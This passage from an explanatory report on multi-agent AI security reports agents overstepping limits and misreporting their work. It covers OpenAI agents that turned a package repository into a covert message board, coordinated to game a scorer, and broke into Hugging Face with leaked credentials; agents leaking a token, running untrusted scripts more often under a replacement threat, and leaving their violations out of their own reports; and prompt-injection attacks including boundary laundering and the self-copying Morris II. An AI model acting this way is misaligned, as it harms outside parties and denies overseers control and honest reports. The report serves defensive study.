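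CaMeL's original paper didn't formally prove that the system is secure. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a proof for a small programming language in which researchers can write agents like CaMeL. It proves that changes to data labelled untrusted can't influence any value that tests as trusted. In its version of a CaMeL program, a recipient's address is still labelled untrusted after the quarantined model extracts it from an email, so a policy can rely on the label. The proof applies to a product only as far as the product behaves like the language.

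### CaMeL agents that call other agents

The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An orchestrator could ask one agent to read a database of job applicants and another to send emails and Slack messages. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside address.

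The first two agents behaved correctly. The planted text stayed in variables, and their programs were the same with and without it. Then the orchestrator's program sent the messaging agent a request, roughly "send this summary to Julie via Slack", with the summary's text appended. That agent's planner treated the whole message as its user's request, found an instruction to email the data, and wrote a program that did so. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The shop's payments agent could fail in the same way when it receives a task from the complaints agent. In 2023, Willison had already warned of this risk in feeding one model's output into another's prompt.

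The agents ran without data-flow policies, but a policy at the last agent would have had little information to act on, because the planted instruction reached that agent presented as the user's own words.

Multi-CaMeL addresses the gap by splitting each request that one agent sends another into two parts. One part holds instructions written by the calling agent's planner, which the next planner may read. The other holds values that came from tools, which keep their labels and stay hidden from the next planner. On an extended AgentDojo with several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The improvement from 0.2% to zero is tiny and suggests that the benchmark's attacks rarely exploit the gap. The job-applicant attack is better evidence for the two-part request because it targeted the gap and worked even though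 each agent kept its own guarantee. Multi-CaMeL completes fewer tasks than the unprotected system, but the loss is modest with the strongest of the five models tested.

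## Shared boards and files as unplanned channels: OpenAI's agents in July 2026

Systems like CaMeL put their checks where one component hands something to another, so the builder has to know where that happens. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills by running tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs). It meant to keep the agents from communicating, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave notes for one another. In five days they posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outsider had planted instructions, and nobody had set the agents up as a team.

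OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as an outside account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period and could remove confidential details from their text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

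### How a software store became a message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string. To install software, they used Artifactory, a repository that keeps copies of packages so that sandboxes don't have to fetch them from the internet. An agent could also create entries in the repository, and any other agent could list them. This made the repository a shared file, like the cache that connected two jobs in Cline's release pipeline, although a diagram would show only a one-way supply of software.

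Agents had begun leaving notes before the test. On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the repository that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own. According to OpenAI, they used access it had given them and did not exploit any flaw.

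On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board, and they decided to let it continue. A week later, heavy use by the agents brought the repository down. OpenAI replaced it with an empty one, which erased the messages, and the incident response leads didn't yet see how important the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as a series of warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

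The agents' habit of communicating through improvised channels persisted after the messages were erased. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased research model, which had been in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels, which training then sometimes rewarded. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed flat during one training run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

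On 8 July, agents in the new repository found that they could write messages in the names of directories. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had concluded that its task was impossible, and posted this:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. Unlike stages in a strict pipeline, these agents could ask for what they lacked, and most of those that asked had no legitimate way to finish their tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

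### Conventions that nobody wrote down in advance

The agents made up rules for this new interface as problems came up, and METR traced several of them.

| Convention | Problem it addressed | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Starting each message with "zz" | The usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so other entries could hide messages | Nearly universal |
| Splitting files across many entries | A directory name holds little text | Investigators identified 5,855 files and could decode 4,489 |
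| Personal mailboxes | The main list had grown too long to read | Nobody wrote to the first one, but a later one collected 124 entries |
| HOLD, VETO and named owners | Agents overwrote one another's work | Mixed: one agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, then went ahead |
| Cryptographic signatures | Anyone could post under any name | At least 19 agents used them, for 429 messages |

The signatures first appeared on 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an action. As with the signed tokens that Safin and colleagues tested, a valid signature didn't mean the sender was authorized to give the order. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

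A shared board can be a good design. PentesterLab (2026), in a weekly digest of security news, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents found many that others working on separate assignments had missed. In that experiment, someone had decided beforehand who would share the forum and what it was for.

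### What the messages did to agents that read them

The agents with impossible tasks kept trying to get a passing score, and within hours they had worked out how to compute the secret strings. But after reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI had set up no such check. An agent couldn't easily test whether the check existed, because submitting an answer ended its run, so agents passed the belief to one another as fact. When PHASEONE10841 handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, it described the scorer as strict. The newcomer, which METR calls PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI had part of the name removed, then organised hundreds of agents to get around the nonexistent check. Pipelines can also carry an early mistake forward, but here one mistake reached hundreds of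 agents.

PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, and agents often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Some assignments were to run experiments that would probably ruin the agents' own tasks but give the others useful information. One agent agreed to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off. Another agent reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have gone through with it.

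The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search for information. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. The next morning it found a way to read files on the company's servers, and another agent reproduced the method and posted it. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. Hugging Face had locked the agents out by 13 July. According to OpenAI, they had by then run code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

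METR had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

METR didn't have time to check these labels carefully. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they saw an opportunity on the board, and a minority joined because another agent had told them to. A prompt injection filter would probably not flag a post reporting that certain credentials work, because the post contains no instructions.

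Agents could also use messages to restrain each other. One agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (tricking people into giving access), and the first dropped the idea. But both were treating the board as their authority. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what others were doing, and none of them did.

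### Text that makes its readers copy it

Methods and conventions spread on the board because agents found them useful and copied them. An attacker can also write text that tells the agent reading it to copy it. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, named after the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the internet in 1988.

They targeted a test assistant that saved incoming email and looked up relevant messages when drafting replies. The planted email told the model to repeat the whole instruction in its reply, along with private details from other messages. The reply carried both to another person, whose assistant also saved the email and could repeat its contents in later replies. The researchers ran the test in their own set-up with Google and OpenAI models of the time, so it showed that such text can work but not how far it would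 spread among real users.

How far it gets depends on how many readers each copy has. Suppose each copy reaches m assistants, and each of them passes it on with probability q. The number of copies grows from one round to the next only if

m × q > 1

In a pipeline where each stage has one successor, m is 1, so planted text can travel to the end but can't multiply. If 20 colleagues' assistants read each email, the text multiplies when each assistant has a 6% chance of repeating it. A board with 500 readers lowers the threshold to 0.2%. Training a model to resist planted text lowers q, the chance that a reader repeats it, but adding one shared file can raise m enough to far outweigh that reduction.

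Shared files also carry text from one session to later ones. Many agents load a file of notes or standing instructions whenever they start, and some can edit that file. If the shop's assistant wrote "refunds of £380 need no check" into such a file after reading the kettle email, every later session would begin with that line, and nothing in it would show that it came from the customer. A rule like SARA's, under which untrusted text gains no authority by reappearing, would help only if the file recorded where each line came from. Requiring a person to approve changes to the file would also help.

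None of the board messages that METR quotes contains an instruction to copy it, but what the agents stored remained after they stopped running. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different research model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the repository, and used them to regain administrator access. METR also noticed that a later group of agents found the board after 13 July and began signing messages as earlier agents had. These agents had never run alongside the ones whose work they were using.

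### What the investigators could reconstruct

The board's text survived, so investigators could read what the agents had exchanged. Hidden states would have been much less useful to them. METR received about 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, which came to around 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. It also received about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. To check coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the transcripts included the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and recorded a little over 90% of the activity itself.

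The board alone would have misled them. They first took "PHASEONE" in the messages for a stage of some large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually PHASEONE[big]. They became confident that each name belonged to one agent only when a fuller set of transcripts let them trace nearly any message to its writer. Even PHASEONE10841 wrongly thought that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, when its own post had prompted many of them.

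The record has other gaps. The agents also communicated elsewhere, most transcripts lack small stretches, and at least 7% contain entries that agents had altered in small tests. There was far too much data for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. In one case it summarised an agent's dishonest description of a malicious code change without making clear that the change was malicious. METR didn't catch the model lying but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

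The agents' motives are the hardest thing to establish. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal solutions, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Both motives appear in most of the 100 labelled transcripts, and METR says they were often hard to tell apart. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions better would do little to stop agents that were trying to understand the scorer.

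One agent did state why it carried on. In its reasoning, which the other agents couldn't read, it wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." This suggests that seeing others take part mattered, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what determined its choice, and nobody can rerun the July incident without the peers to check.

### Check Point's test of peer influence

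In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, describes an experiment the company ran. An agent on a simulated finance team had to write a report. It needed a file from a folder that its instructions told it not to open, so it could obey only by reporting that it was stuck and asking for help. Before each step, it read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers had scripted all the updates, so they could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

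The agent opened the folder less often when teammates pressed it to break the rule. It did so in 33% of runs without such pressure, 11% when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, 9% when they argued that a quick look would do less harm than the delay, and 17% when one asked it to return a favour.

Teammates who changed sides had the opposite effect. They first posted that they would respect the rule, then reported that they had reconsidered and opened the folder. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do the same.

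| Teammates who changed sides | Runs in which the agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Four | 74% |
| Eight | 98% |

Laurmaa suggests that a reversal looks like a sign of new information, while someone who argues for a violation from the start is easier to recognise as a source of pressure. This seems plausible, and the agent's response was not entirely foolish, because eight colleagues who change their minds at once may well know something. But the messages gave no evidence that anyone had lifted the rule.

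The agent gave no reason for about 90% of the more than 400 violations that followed a reversal. For the other 40 or so, it cited an unverified message saying that the restriction had been lifted, and it never named a teammate. Someone reading only that agent's log would have found either no explanation or a misleading one, and the teammates' influence shows up only when runs are compared.

The researchers had tuned the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time without any influence. The jump to 98% therefore shows how much peers can sway an agent that is already undecided, and a firmer rule might hold much better. Check Point doesn't name the model, tested one situation and sells a product for this problem, and the results haven't been peer reviewed. The rule was also only a sentence in the instructions. An access permission on the folder would have kept the rate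 at zero however many teammates changed sides.

### AE Studio's test with a secret token

The second experiment gave agents an incentive to break a rule. According to TechRadar's *I would imagine this being a problem not only for secret keys*, researchers at the company AE Studio gave nine coding agents a faulty pricing service to repair and a secret token to protect. The solution was on a forum with 24 other agents, but agents could join only by handing over the token and running a setup script from an untrusted source.

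In 181 trials with this group of agents, the coding agents gave up the token in 15% and ran the script in 24%, compared with 2% and 0% on ordinary forums. When the researchers also told agents that this was their last attempt and that they would be replaced if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat.

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol refused every request in 50 trials, while most of the leaks came from cheaper models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. TechRadar presents this as an effect of price. But those two are also open-weight models from other developers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of price from the effects of those differences.

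The researchers then checked whether the agents would admit what they had done.

| Action | Cases | Reported without prompting | Admitted when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up the token | 43 | 8 | 43 |
| Ran the script | 117 | 15 | 109 |

These counts don't match the rates above, since 15% of 181 is 27 and 24% is 43. They probably come from a larger set of runs, but the article doesn't explain them. It is a news report of an internal hackathon and hasn't been peer-reviewed, so the exact figures are less reliable than the large gap between the last two columns.

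The agents' own summaries omitted more than four in five of these events, but asking the agents directly revealed nearly all of them. Check Point's agent, however, gave no useful explanation of why it had acted. An agent can usually report what it did when asked, because its context still contains those actions, but it may have no accurate record of what influenced it. Laurmaa therefore recommends saving every message an agent received before each action, in order. METR had to reconstruct much of that order for the July board because the transcripts had no times for individual actions.
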